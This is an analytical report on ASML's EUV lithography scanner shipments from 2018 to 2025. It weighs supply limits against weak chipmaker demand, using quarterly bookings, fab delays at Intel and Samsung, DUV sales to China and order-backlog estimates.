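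Customers may have exaggerated their demand, because they could say they wanted more machines without paying anything. That possibility is a serious problem for the 40 percent figure, but less of a problem for the claim that supply limited shipments. If customers said they wanted 77 EUV scanners and capacity was 55, about 29 percent of that stated demand would have to be false for there to have been no shortage. If the gap was smaller, less exaggeration would have been enough.

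At the end of 2021 ASML also held €8.5 billion in down payments from chipmakers, mainly from EUV orders. Customers were buying upgrades to get more wafers out of machines they already owned, which would make little sense if they only wanted a place in the queue. Orders held up through the end of 2022, with EUV bookings of €3.4 billion in the fourth quarter, according to ASML (2023).

Some chipmakers may still have taken scanners in 2022 that they turned out not to need until later. That would have reduced demand in the following years, but it wouldn't change what limited shipments in 2022, because the chipmakers were willing to take the machines at the time.

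### Year by year

| Year | What limited shipments | Confidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mostly slow adoption of an immature scanner, with some production delays | Low | ASML never said how many of the missing scanners were due to each cause |
| 2019 | Supply, by about four scanners | Moderate | The target itself reflected modest demand in 2018 |
| 2020 | Demand, as customers delayed new processes and fabs | Moderate | The pandemic may also have slowed production |
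| 2021 | Supply of modules, after customers had cut their plans in 2020 | High | ASML could have ordered more modules at its own risk |
| 2022 | Supply | High that there was a shortage, low on its size | The 40 percent estimate was not specific to EUV and included orders nobody had placed |

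## Why did EUV orders and shipments weaken in 2023–2025?

In November 2022, ASML announced plans to expand its capacity to 90 Low-NA scanners a year by 2025 or 2026. It recognised sales of 42 in 2024 and 44 in 2025. Sales fell short of the planned capacity mostly because chipmakers postponed new fabs and the scanners meant for them. ASML then slowed its spending on staff and materials. The evidence for 2023 is more mixed, because ASML still had some supply problems when customers began to postpone deliveries.

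### Orders from quarter to quarter

ASML's net bookings fell from €30.7 billion in 2022 to €20.0 billion in 2023 and €18.9 billion in 2024, then recovered to €28.0 billion in 2025. The table shows the quarterly figures from ASML's results releases, from ASML (2023) to ASML (2026). The last column gives total EUV bookings over the latest four quarters.

| Quarter | Net bookings (€bn) | EUV (€bn) | EUV share | EUV, four quarters (€bn) |
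|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 43% | |
| Q2 2023 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 36% | |
| Q3 2023 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 19% | 7.1 |
| Q4 2023 | 9.2 | 5.6 | 61% | 9.3 |
| Q1 2024 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 18% | 8.4 |
| Q2 2024 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 45% | 9.3 |
| Q3 2024 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 53% | 10.2 |
| Q4 2024 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 42% | 7.6 |
| Q1 2025 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 30% | 8.1 |
| Q2 2025 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 42% | 7.9 |
| Q3 2025 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 67% | 10.1 |
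| Q4 2025 | 13.2 | 7.4 | 56% | 14.5 |

EUV orders swing widely from quarter to quarter because each scanner costs so much and few companies buy them. In the second quarter of 2023, ASML recorded €2.0 billion of revenue from 12 EUV systems, or about €170 million each (ASML, 2023). At that price, EUV orders amounted to about three scanners in the third quarter and more than 30 in the fourth. Some customers had delayed orders in the third quarter to manage their cash, according to a summary of that quarter's earnings call (ASML, 2023).

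Memory makers caused much of this swing. Their orders for all ASML products fell from €1.40 billion in the second quarter of 2023 to €520 million in the third, according to an investor's forum post, *ASML Q3 2023 Results* (2023). In the fourth quarter, memory made up 47 percent of bookings (ASML, 2024), which comes to about €4.3 billion.

Adding up four quarters smooths out these jumps, but one very large quarter can still keep the sum high for a year. The sum was €10.2 billion in the autumn of 2024, just as ASML was cutting its forecast, because it still included the €5.6 billion from the end of 2023. One quarter later it fell to €7.6 billion, and it stayed near €8 billion until the middle of 2025.

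From January 2024 through September 2025, chipmakers ordered about €14.7 billion of EUV scanners, 10 percent less than ASML sold. ASML reported EUV system sales of €8.3 billion for 2024, and its full-year and fourth-quarter figures for 2025 imply sales of about €8.0 billion in the first nine months of that year (ASML, 2026). Bookings also include inflation adjustments, so orders for new machines may have been even weaker.

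If scanners had been scarce, orders should have exceeded sales, unless ASML was turning buyers away. But in October 2024 ASML was looking for more buyers. Dassen said the company needed about €2 billion in further EUV orders by the end of December to reach the middle of its 2025 forecast.

### 2023: unready fabs and a chip downturn

In April 2023 ASML still said that overall demand exceeded its capacity for the year, although some major customers were changing their delivery dates. Three months later it lowered its forecast for EUV revenue growth from 40 percent to 25 percent. Wennink attributed this mainly to customers whose fabs weren't ready, and partly to ASML's remaining supply chain problems. DIGITIMES reported that he blamed the fab delays on "skills issues" in Taiwan and the United States.

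If ASML could have delivered these scanners on time, customers limited that year's shipments, even though they still wanted the machines. Wennink expected chipmakers to open several advanced logic fabs in 2025, for which they would need scanners in 2024.

The wider chip market was also weak. Stocks of unsold chips were very high, so chipmakers processed fewer wafers and ran their scanners less. They also put off the upgrades they had been buying a year earlier. A chipmaker with idle scanners has little reason to buy more for the products it already makes, though it may still need some for its next process generation.

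Memory was weaker than logic. In July 2023 Wennink saw an early turning point in logic but none in memory. He said the leading memory makers were buying EUV scanners to move to their next process generation, and that investors shouldn't expect those machines to increase memory output right away. By October ASML (2023) expected 2024 to be a "transition year" with sales about the same as in 2023.

Orders surged at the end of 2023, but in January ASML (2024) kept its conservative view of 2024 and still expected significant growth in 2025.

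### The October 2024 forecast cut

Much of the growth ASML had expected for 2025 did not happen. In October 2024, the company cut its 2025 sales forecast from €30–40 billion to €30–35 billion (ASML, 2024). It also lowered its expected gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, from 54–56 percent to 51–53 percent.

In a video interview published with the results, Dassen said a significant reduction in Low-NA scanners was the main reason for the lower sales forecast. ASML (2024) now expected to sell fewer than 50 of them in 2025. On the next day's investor call, a Bank of America analyst put the reduction at 20 to 25 scanners, which suggests an earlier forecast of 70 to 75. Fouquet, by then chief executive, neither confirmed nor corrected the analyst's number.

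On that call, ASML (2024) gave two causes. Sales of phones and PCs were recovering more slowly than chipmakers had hoped, which made nearly all of them cautious. Some logic makers were also losing out to competitors, so they were introducing new processes more slowly and postponing fabs. Dassen said more than two customers had changed their plans, after an analyst mentioned two large ones.

Demand for AI chips was strong throughout. In July 2024, ASML (2024) credited AI with most of the industry's recovery, and Fouquet told investors in October that without it "the market would be very sad". But this demand did not yet require enough new fabs to make up for weakness elsewhere. Memory makers, for example, were mostly converting existing production to high-bandwidth memory and DDR5, a newer type of ordinary DRAM, and adding little capacity.

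If scanners had been scarce, other chipmakers would have taken the delivery slots freed by postponements, as they did in 2021. A UBS analyst asked why this wasn't happening. Fouquet said that the shift of business towards stronger chipmakers might not have "played out fully yet", and later confirmed that ASML's 2025 forecast included no gains from that shift.

The same analyst also suggested that customers had given ASML overly optimistic forecasts because EUV scanners had been so scarce. Fouquet didn't rule this out. If the analyst was right, some of the demand behind ASML's 2022 expansion plan had never been real. But Fouquet said customers were delaying their fabs rather than abandoning them, so the missing scanners were nominally postponed to 2026.

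### 2025: orders that came too late

Orders stayed weak for most of the next year. In January, ASML (2025) noted that the growth of AI was not benefiting all of its customers equally. In April, ASML (2025) said new American tariffs had added to the uncertainty. In July, ASML (2025) said it was preparing for growth in 2026 but could not confirm it.

The outlook improved in the autumn, when ASML (2025) reported that AI investment was reaching more makers of advanced logic and DRAM. Net bookings then rose to €13.2 billion in the fourth quarter, nearly twice the €6.85 billion that analysts had expected, according to Bloomberg's *ASML Investors Press Executives on Outlook Despite Bookings Beat* (2026). Chipmakers ordered more EUV equipment in those three months than in the previous nine. Because lead times were a year or more, these orders could add little to 2025 shipments.

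### Output against plan

| Year | What ASML expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | EUV revenue up 40 percent, or roughly 58 systems; about 52 systems by July | 53 recognised, probably a little over 40 shipped |
| 2024 | Total sales similar to 2023 | Total sales up 3 percent, but EUV sales down 9 percent, with 44 systems recognised |
| 2025 | A significant rise in EUV units; fewer than 50 Low-NA from October 2024 | 44 Low-NA and four High-NA recognised |

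The 2023 figure of 58 systems is an estimate, scaled up from the July forecast of 52 on the assumption that revenue per system stayed the same.

ASML recognised revenue on 53 EUV systems in 2023, one more than the July forecast, but it shipped far fewer. It shipped 13 in the second quarter and ten in each of the next two, an average of 11 a quarter. At that pace it would have shipped 44 in a full year, compared with 54 in 2022. If the 53 included all 14 scanners that shipped in 2022 but had not yet been recognised, then ASML's 2023 shipments were the other 39 plus any scanners it shipped that year but recognised in 2024.

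Shipments therefore fell in 2023 while recognised sales rose by 13 systems. They fell partly because fast shipment had brought deliveries forward into 2022. In July 2023 Wennink spoke of shipping about 52 systems, but only 20 left the factory in the second half of the year, so he was probably counting recognised sales.

The largest shortfall was in 2025. If the Bank of America analyst's figure is about right, ASML recognised revenue on around 40 percent fewer Low-NA scanners than it had expected before October 2024. Dassen confirmed that the new number was substantially below ASML's November 2022 plans.

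### Signs of slack at ASML

Asked in October 2024 how ASML was adjusting its capacity targets, Fouquet said the company was continuing long projects such as buildings but had slowed short-term investment in people and materials. "We don't have to do that today," he said. This is the most direct evidence of spare capacity, since a company that could not keep up with orders would want more staff and parts.

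ASML had kept to its capacity plans for more than a year before that. In July 2023 Wennink saw no reason to reduce the plans for 2024, because parts took 12 to 18 months to come through the supply chain and a cut would have left ASML unable to deliver in 2025. In April 2024 ASML was still investing in capacity, although it had booked only €656 million of EUV orders in the previous quarter (ASML, 2024).

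ASML had also considered building some scanners early in quiet years, in case it could not meet demand in busy ones. Fouquet said in October 2024 that the company saw no need for this in a slow market unless a customer asked. ASML could therefore have used spare capacity to build ahead, but chose not to.

Delivery times also suggest that ASML had spare capacity. Dassen thought ASML could probably still deliver EUV scanners in 2025 if customers ordered them in the first quarter of that year. An order placed at the end of March would then take nine months at most. That would be possible only if ASML had unfilled production slots or a stock of parts or machines.

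ASML's EUV inventory was also growing, for both Low-NA and High-NA. Dassen attributed this to longer build times and preparation for future growth, and he expected the inventory to shrink once orders returned. The larger inventory and lower down payments held free cash flow to €534 million in the third quarter of 2024, when net income was €2.1 billion. Dassen didn't say how much of the inventory was finished scanners. Longer build times leave more unfinished work in a factory, so the inventory is weaker evidence of slack than the cut in short-term spending.

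None of these statements includes a figure for idle capacity. ASML shipped 54 EUV scanners in 2022. If it could still ship that many in 2024, it had room for about ten more than the 44 it recognised as sales that year, but its capacity may have been lower because it was building more complicated machines by then.

### Could production problems explain it?

Supply problems played some part in 2023. ASML's July forecast was about six systems below its earlier one, a change Wennink attributed primarily to customers' timing. If "primarily" means more than half, ASML's own supply problems accounted for fewer than three of those systems. ASML's April statement that demand exceeded capacity covered all products, but by July ASML (2023) made that claim only for DUV.

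The change of model in 2024 and 2025 is a more plausible explanation. ASML was replacing the NXE:3600D with the faster NXE:3800E. To make the same number of exposures, a chipmaker would need 27 percent fewer of the new machines than of the old ones. Some chipmakers may also have waited for scanners that met the full specification, which ASML planned to ship from early 2025 after first demonstrating the full speed in its factory in the third quarter of 2024.

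However, when ASML made its plans in November 2022, it already expected the NXE:3800E to dominate sales in 2025, and even expected to sell a few of a later model, the NXE:4000. The faster machine can help explain why chipmakers needed fewer scanners than they would have with the old model, but not why sales fell so far short of a plan that already allowed for it. According to Dassen, the weak market also meant that ASML would sell more of the older NXE:3600D in 2025 than it had planned. ASML (2025) reported that the mix of models in the first quarter was somewhat newer than he had feared.

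High-NA scanners may have taken cleanroom space and experienced staff away from Low-NA production. ASML recognised revenue on only two of them in 2024 and four in 2025, but even these few could have noticeably reduced Low-NA output because they were new and slow to build. If each took as much factory time as three Low-NA scanners, a ratio chosen only for illustration, the four in 2025 would have displaced 12 Low-NA scanners.

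The order figures count against this explanation, and against production problems in general for 2024 and most of 2025. If chipmakers had been unable to get the Low-NA scanners they wanted, they would have kept ordering, and orders would have exceeded sales. Instead, orders were 10 percent lower than sales, and ASML was trying to fill its order book for 2025. The evidence for 2023 is less clear, since EUV orders of €9.3 billion roughly matched sales of about €9.1 billion.

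### How DUV sales to China hid the weakness

ASML's total sales rose in each of these years. Heavy buying of DUV scanners by Chinese chipmakers did much to sustain sales in 2023 and 2024, while the growth in 2025 came from EUV and from servicing and upgrades. On the same day in July 2023 that it lowered its EUV forecast, ASML (2023) raised its forecast for total sales growth from over 25 percent to nearly 30 percent, and for growth in sales outside EUV from 30 percent to about 50 percent.

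About €700 million of the extra revenue came from recording sales earlier. Customers had agreed to a shorter acceptance test for DUV immersion scanners, which print through a film of water, so ASML could count fast-shipped machines as sold when they left the factory. Chinese demand was also strong. Over the previous two years ASML had delivered less than half of what its Chinese customers wanted, and when chipmakers elsewhere postponed DUV scanners, the Chinese customers took them.

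China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 24 percent in the second, according to DIGITIMES. Counterpoint Research put it at 39 percent in the fourth quarter and 29 percent for the whole year, up from 15 percent in 2022.

The export ban kept Chinese buyers from making up for other customers' weak EUV orders in the same way, so it probably reduced shipments in 2024 and 2025.

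In 2024 EUV sales fell by about €0.8 billion, while DUV sales rose by about €0.5 billion. Income from servicing and upgrading installed machines rose by €0.9 billion, and total sales rose by €0.7 billion. China was more important than the small rise in DUV sales suggests, because sales to China were already very high in 2023.

Dassen considered 20 percent a normal share of sales for China, but its share in 2024 was 36 percent. If customers elsewhere had bought the same amount and China had accounted for only 20 percent, ASML's sales that year would have been about €22.6 billion instead of €28.3 billion. Much of the difference came from demand left over from the shortage of 2021 and 2022. Dassen explained that ASML was working through Chinese orders that had piled up when it was short of capacity.

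Dassen expected China's share to return to about 20 percent in 2025. By April ASML (2025) was forecasting slightly more than 25 percent, and the share for the full year was 29 percent. DUV sales fell by 6 percent that year, but EUV sales rose by 39 percent to €11.6 billion, although ASML recognised revenue on only four more EUV systems than in 2024. In October 2025 ASML (2025) expected much lower demand from China in 2026 and a further increase in EUV sales.

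## How much of the slowdown came from Intel and Samsung?

In 2025 ASML sold 26 to 31 fewer Low-NA scanners than it had apparently expected before it cut its forecast in October 2024. Delayed fabs at Intel and Samsung can explain roughly 6 to 18 of that shortfall. The range is wide because neither company has published how many scanners it planned to install, and ASML didn't name the customers behind the cut. ASML blamed several fab delays on "competitive foundry dynamics" (foundries make chips for other companies). Samsung was losing foundry business to TSMC at the time, and analysts also partly blamed Intel for ASML's weaker outlook.

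### Cancelled, postponed or never ordered

A chipmaker that delays a fab can do three different things to ASML, and news reports often run them together.

| What the chipmaker does | What happens to ASML's figures | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels an order | Net bookings and the backlog fall | No public case at Intel or Samsung |
| Postpones a delivery | The order stays in the backlog, and shipments fall unless another buyer takes the slot | Samsung's scanners for Taylor, Texas |
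| Never places the order | Nothing falls, but bookings are lower than they would have been | Probably Intel's scanners for Magdeburg, Germany |

Reuters' *Samsung delays taking deliveries of ASML chip gear* (2024), the best-known report on the subject, said that Samsung had put off deliveries of ASML equipment and was holding back new orders with some other suppliers. Reuters could not establish how many EUV scanners Samsung had ordered. Techzine's summary of the story, *Samsung puts ASML on hold*, added that Samsung had not ordered many machines for the factory. Samsung had ordered some scanners, which ASML was waiting to ship, but a reader could easily conclude from the summary that they were never on order.

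### Samsung had a building but no customers

Samsung began building its fab in Taylor, Texas, in 2022, budgeting $17 billion and planning to start production in 2024. In April 2024 it enlarged the project to as much as $44 billion, with two fabs, a packaging plant and a research centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's Taylor, Texas fab could herald a breakthrough for the chipmaker*. The same month it postponed production to 2026. By July it was delaying equipment orders while it decided whether to make 2 nm chips there instead of the planned 4 nm chips, the hardware site TechPowerUp reported.

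On 18 October 2024, three days after ASML cut its forecast, Reuters reported that, according to three people familiar with the matter, Samsung had postponed ASML deliveries because it had not won any major customers for the fab. Two of them said the delay involved EUV scanners, and one said the scanners had been due earlier in the year. Some other suppliers had sent their staff home from the site. Samsung told Reuters that it still planned to start production in 2026 and that the staff changes were routine.

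Samsung finished the shell of the first fab in late 2024 or early 2025, then left it without expensive tools because it was unsure which process to install and who would buy the chips. It also had little use for more capacity at home. Its foundry fabs were running at only about 50 percent of capacity in the second half of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*, and analysts estimated that its foundry and chip-design units lost 3.18 trillion won (roughly $2.2 billion) that year. Samsung was delaying new foundry lines in Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul, as well.

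ASML's sales to South Korea fell by a third from the previous quarter in the third quarter of 2024, down about €440 million to €889 million. That is the price of two or three EUV scanners at roughly $200 million each. The sales figure also includes DUV equipment and purchases by SK Hynix, so the number of scanners Samsung postponed can't be calculated from it, but the size of the drop makes a very large postponement in that quarter unlikely.

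### Intel had too many fabs planned

Intel announced its Ohio site in January 2022 and expected the first fab there to begin operating in 2025. On 28 February 2025, it said the fab would be completed in 2030 and begin operating in 2030 or 2031. The second fab would follow in 2032. Fortune's *Intel was set to open a multibillion-dollar Ohio semiconductor plant in 2025* (2025) attributed the delays to financial concerns and the departure of Intel's chief executive in December 2024, among other problems.

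Intel's Ohio fab was at a much earlier stage than Samsung's. In Intel's *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* (2025), its manufacturing chief told employees that the company had finished the fab's basement level only in the previous quarter. Intel therefore had nowhere in Ohio to put a scanner in 2025.

By October 2024 Intel had cut its capital spending plan for 2025. On 24 July 2025 its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, cancelled the planned sites in Germany and Poland and slowed construction in Ohio again. Intel had just lost $2.9 billion in one quarter, according to *Intel Cancels Europe Chip Plants, Cuts 21,000 Jobs, Posts $2.9B Loss* (2025), though restructuring and other one-time charges made up much of that. In a message quoted in Industrial Info Resources' *Intel Cancels European Chip Plants, Increases Job Cuts*, Tan wrote that the company had invested "too much, too soon -- without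 adequate demand". He told analysts that Intel would now add capacity only when customers committed to volumes.

The largest project Intel cancelled was its fab in Magdeburg, Germany, at €40 billion including €10 billion in subsidies, according to The Stack's *New Intel CEO kills off 50 billion in global projects*. The cancellation probably had little effect on ASML's shipments through 2025, because Intel had planned to start production there in 2027 and would have needed most of the scanners in 2026 or later. Intel had also put the plans on hold for about a year before giving them up, according to heise online's *Intel gives up Magdeburg fab*. Since scanners have a lead time of a year or more and no fab was under construction, Intel may never have ordered them. The $4.6 billion Polish plant would not have needed EUV, because it would have assembled and tested chips.

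### How many scanners were missing?

A fab's size is usually given in wafer starts, the number of wafers it begins to process each month. The best published figures relating wafer starts to scanners are for Intel's Arizona campus. Its newest working fab, Fab 52, can start about 40,000 wafers a month when fully equipped. Fab 52 had four EUV scanners in late 2025, and Intel planned at least 15 for the whole campus, according to 3DTested's *Intel's Fab 52 is bigger and better equipped than TSMC's Arizona facilities*.

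Four scanners are probably too few for 40,000 wafers a month. Three process 160 wafers an hour each and the fourth 220, so if they run 80 percent of the time they can make about 409,000 exposures a month. That allows only about ten EUV exposures per wafer, and fewer if the scanners run below their full specification. Fab 52 was still increasing its output, so the four were more likely a first batch than the full set.

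The figure of 15 is more useful, but it isn't clear how many wafers those scanners would process. If they were meant for Fab 52 and an equally large neighbour, Fab 62, the ratio would be about two scanners per 10,000 monthly wafer starts. If Fab 52 alone needed all 15, it would be about four. Calculating from scanner throughput gives similar numbers. At full speed and 20 exposures per wafer, one scanner can support about 6,400 wafers a month, so 10,000 monthly wafers would need 1.6 scanners, or 3.1 at half that speed.

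The estimate below covers the two fabs that might have taken scanners in 2025, Taylor's first and Ohio's first. It rests on these assumptions:

- Each fab needs two to four scanners per 10,000 monthly wafer starts.
- Taylor's planned output was between 20,000 wafers a month, an early industry estimate, and the 50,000 that Samsung now expects. Both figures come from the research firm TrendForce.
- Ohio's first fab would have matched Fab 52, at 40,000 wafers a month. Intel has not published a figure for it.
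- Each fab would have received half its full set in 2025. Fab 52 had a quarter to a half of its set at a similar stage.

| Fab | Wafer starts a month | Scanners per 10,000 | Full set | Delivered in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor, low case | 20,000 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Taylor, high case | 50,000 | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| Ohio, low case | 40,000 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Ohio, high case | 40,000 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Both, low case | | | 12 | 6 |
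| Both, high case | | | 36 | 18 |

On these assumptions, the two fabs account for 6 to 18 of the 26 to 31 scanners missing from ASML's apparent forecast for 2025, or between a fifth and about 70 percent. They explain a smaller share, 13 to 39 percent, of the 46-scanner gap between sales and the November 2022 plan for a capacity of 90 Low-NA scanners a year. Even if both fabs had taken their full sets of scanners in a single year, ten of the 46 would remain unexplained in the high case.

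The true number could fall outside the range, and correcting most of the likely errors would lower the estimate. Fortune described the February 2025 delay in Ohio as the latest of several, so ASML may have removed some or all of the Ohio scanners from its forecast before October 2024. If it removed them all, only Taylor's two to ten would help explain the forecast cut. Some of Taylor's scanners were also due in 2024, and Intel could have sent machines meant for Ohio to Arizona instead. The main reason the number could be higher is that it leaves out the delayed foundry lines in Pyeongtaek. They probably needed EUV scanners too, but there is no published wafer figure from which to estimate how many.

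### Why didn't other chipmakers take the slots?

TSMC was the obvious candidate to take more scanners in 2024. It was making more high-end chips to meet AI demand, and by early that year it had 61.7 percent of the foundry market, against Samsung's 11 percent. But in September 2023 it had told its main suppliers to delay deliveries of high-end tools, according to a Reuters report summarised in S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *TSMC requests vendors to delay chip-equipment deliveries*, which linked the decision to costs and an uncertain market. Scanners take a year or more to arrive, so a company delaying deliveries in late 2023 was unlikely to have much spare factory space waiting for them in 2024.

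A lack of cleanroom space would have made it hard for TSMC to absorb 18 more scanners. TSMC typically builds fabs in modules of about 20,000 wafer starts a month, each of which would need four to eight scanners at the ratios above, so it would have needed three to five additional modules with finished cleanrooms. Samsung took more than two years to finish the shell of its Taylor fab. A chipmaker that wanted extra space for 2025 would have had to start building in 2022 or early 2023, just as the chip market was turning down.

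Few chipmakers had cleanroom space ready for more scanners. Intel's Ohio site was still at basement level, and Samsung had halted work on P5, the last fab planned for its Pyeongtaek site. Memory makers were mostly converting existing lines. TSMC expected volume production at its first Arizona fab in 2025, but it had already planned that expansion, so it would not have made up for cuts elsewhere. The only large cleanroom without enough tools was Samsung's at Taylor, which TSMC could not realistically use for its scanners.

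TSMC could also get more wafers from scanners it already owned by running them for more hours or buying upgrades. A chipmaker that ran 100 scanners for 90 percent of the hours in a month instead of 80 percent would gain as much output as it would from 12 or 13 new machines. TSMC doesn't publish these figures, so it is hard to say how much it gained this way, but ASML's EUV revenue shifted towards upgrades in 2025, which suggests a large effect across all of ASML's customers.

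Moving a chip from Samsung to TSMC may also reduce the number of scanners the industry needs, because a chipmaker with a higher yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) can process fewer wafers. Samsung's 2 nm yield was reportedly still near 55 percent in April 2026. A competitor with a yield of 80 percent, a number chosen for illustration, could make the same number of working chips from 31 percent fewer wafers. TSMC therefore did not need to buy a scanner for every one that Samsung did not take delivery of.

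### The reversal in 2025 and 2026

Samsung found a customer for its Taylor fab in July 2025, when it signed a $16.5 billion contract to make AI chips for Tesla through 2033. It then began fitting out the fab. Samsung was due to start testing EUV scanners there in March 2026, about two years after the original date for the postponed deliveries, and it held a ceremony in April to mark the arrival of equipment. In June, ASML sent engineers from its South Korean unit to the site for six to eight weeks, according to *Samsung's Texas fab gains momentum with the arrival of ASML engineers* (Wang, 2026). The Taylor scanners were therefore postponed rather than lost, although Samsung may since have changed the number or the model.

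Samsung has said that "starting production" at Taylor means completing preparations for mass production by the end of 2026, as TrendForce noted. Nam (2026) reported in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* that Samsung had finished adapting the chip's design to its own 2 nm process by July. In September, Farooqui (2026) reported in *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* that work on Tesla's chips had brought production forward. Tom's Hardware expected full mass production in 2027, and volume production of Tesla's later AI6 chip towards the end of that year.

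*Samsung steps up Taylor Fab 2 preparations as foundry capacity tightens* (Wang, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Samsung was asking equipment suppliers to complete safety paperwork for a second Taylor fab, months before construction was due to begin. Its memory business was moving faster. By July, Samsung had restarted P5 and was close to ordering more than 10 trillion won (about $7 billion) of equipment for it, according to the Korean article *삼성 평택 5공장, 10조+α 반도체 장비 발주 임박* (Kwon, 2026). That sum covers every kind of tool, so it doesn't show how much Samsung is spending on scanners. But South Korea's imports of lithography equipment in April 2026 were almost four times as high as a year earlier, according to *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (SemiAnalysis, 2026), though these include machines for SK Hynix as well as Samsung, and DUV as well as EUV. Samsung also plans to use High-NA scanners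 to mass-produce DRAM by 2028, according to *Samsung, ASML expand partnership to introduce next-gen lithography by 2028* (Nam, 2026).

Intel changed course even more abruptly. A year after cancelling the European sites for lack of demand, Tan told analysts that Intel could not make enough chips and would remain short through the fourth quarter of 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel says supply, not demand, is its ceiling*). Intel raised its 2026 capital spending plan from $18 billion to $20 billion, and the Chinese article *CPU供不应求* (Yang, 2026) reported that it expected to spend more in 2027. Intel also committed $5.7 billion to expanding production of server processors, which Tom's Hardware's *Intel commits 5.7 billion to Ireland* said would go to its existing Irish site.

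Intel spent the new money first at sites where it already had buildings. In October 2026 it was installing production tools in Fab 62 in Arizona, with mass production due by late 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. The campus had four EUV scanners in late 2025, so if Intel still planned to have at least 15 there, it had at least 11 more to install after that. It hadn't said how many it had ordered. Intel's manufacturing chief said in ASML's July announcement that qualifying some layers for High-NA scanners had raised output from the tools it already had.

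Intel's Ohio site has been much slower to recover. *Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction* (Hess, 2026) reported that Intel was paying bonuses for overtime there by August 2026, but *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (Vugrincic, 2026) reported that it was still adjusting the timetable to customer demand that month. Workers installed a major steel truss in October, and EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel's Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* gave the same opening dates that Intel had set 20 months earlier.

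### Two struggling firms or weak demand?

Arguably, demand for advanced chips was never weak in 2024 and 2025, and Intel and Samsung failed to win it. Good evidence supports part of this. AI chips were selling well, TSMC was gaining market share, and Samsung had a nearly finished fab with no major customer. Tom's Hardware judged that yield constrained Samsung's 2 nm business more than either capacity or customers did.

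But Intel's and Samsung's problems can't explain the whole slowdown, since slow phone and PC sales had made nearly all of ASML's customers cautious. The estimate for Taylor and Ohio also leaves 8 to 25 of the missing scanners in 2025 unexplained.

Also, not every scanner that Intel and Samsung didn't take was lost demand. Both companies had planned fabs for contracts they hadn't yet won, and they were competing with TSMC for many of the same customers. If all three had bought scanners to make the same chips, some would have stood idle. If Samsung had won a large order away from TSMC, TSMC might have bought fewer scanners. The 6 to 18 scanners are therefore closer to an upper estimate of the sales ASML lost because of the two companies' troubles, and its earlier forecast probably counted some chip demand more than once.

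Under either explanation, demand limited ASML's shipments in 2024 and most of 2025, because ASML could have built more scanners than chipmakers would take. Which explanation is right matters more for how quickly scanner orders can rise when demand for chips does. If chip buyers generally want fewer chips, a recovery should bring orders from every chipmaker with room for more tools. But if they want plenty of chips and trust only TSMC to make them, scanner orders depend largely on how fast TSMC is willing to expand.

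Intel's shortage in 2026 shows that its problem in 2025 was partly a poor forecast. It cut back for lack of committed customers only months before it began to run short of chips. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James 2026) describes a company that cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. ASML could only ship to the fabs that Intel chose to finish. If Intel had kept Ohio on its original schedule, it would have needed scanners there in 2024 and 2025, when ASML had capacity to spare. It will now need them around 2030.

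## What do the order backlog and tool prices reveal?

A large order backlog and rising prices don't necessarily mean that supply is limiting EUV shipments. According to ASML, its backlog was €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, about 19 months of system sales. But the backlog was about as large at the end of 2023, and less than a year later ASML was looking for more EUV orders to fill 2025. The average price of an EUV scanner more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, but much of the increase came with faster machines.

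### The backlog from 2020 to 2025

ASML's order and sales figures are enough to estimate the backlog at earlier year-ends:

backlog at start of year = backlog at end of year − net bookings + system sales

For 2025, the calculation is 38.8 − 28.0 + 24.5, which gives a backlog of €35.3 billion at the end of 2024. The table repeats the calculation back to 2020, using the system sales in ASML's accounts. "Cover" is the backlog divided by a year's system sales.

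| End of | Net bookings (€bn) | System sales (€bn) | Backlog (€bn) | Cover, same year's sales | Cover, next year's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 11.3 | 10.3 | about 12 | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| 2021 | 26.2 | 13.7 | about 25 | 1.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 2022 | 30.7 | 15.4 | about 40 | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 2023 | 20.0 | 21.9 | about 38 | 1.7 years | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 18.9 | 21.8 | about 35 | 1.6 years | 1.4 years |
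| 2025 | 28.0 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 1.6 years | 1.2 years |

All the backlog values except the last are estimates and could be off by a billion or two, because ASML adjusts its orders for inflation and other changes. The last figure for cover assumes 2026 system sales of about €33 billion, roughly what ASML's forecasts imply in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the July investor call.

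The same subtraction gives the change in the EUV backlog. EUV orders exceeded EUV sales by about €0.2 billion in 2023, fell short by €0.7 billion in 2024 and exceeded them by €2.9 billion in 2025. So the EUV backlog shrank by only about €0.5 billion during 2023 and 2024, the price of about three scanners, while the rest of the backlog, mainly DUV, shrank by more than €4 billion.

### What years of cover measure

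A company can have a large backlog without any shortage. Suppose orders and sales are steady, and every customer orders 20 months before ASML can book the sale. The backlog will then equal 20 months of sales, or 1.7 years, even if ASML delivers every machine on the day the customer wants it.

A lead time of twenty months is realistic, since suppliers start on a scanner's modules about that long before installation. The order backlog covered 1.6 to 1.7 years at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is roughly what normal production times would produce.

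Backlog cover was clearly higher only at the end of 2022, at 2.6 years, and fast shipment accounts for some of that. Counting about €2.2 billion of fast-shipped machines as sales would reduce cover to roughly 2.2 years, which is still long and fits the other evidence of a shortage in 2022.

The order backlog, divided by the following year's sales, was lowest just before supply became tight. The ratio was 0.9 at the end of 2020, before ASML ran out of modules in 2021, and 1.2 at the end of 2025, before the surge of 2026. It was 1.8 at the end of 2023, before a period of slack.

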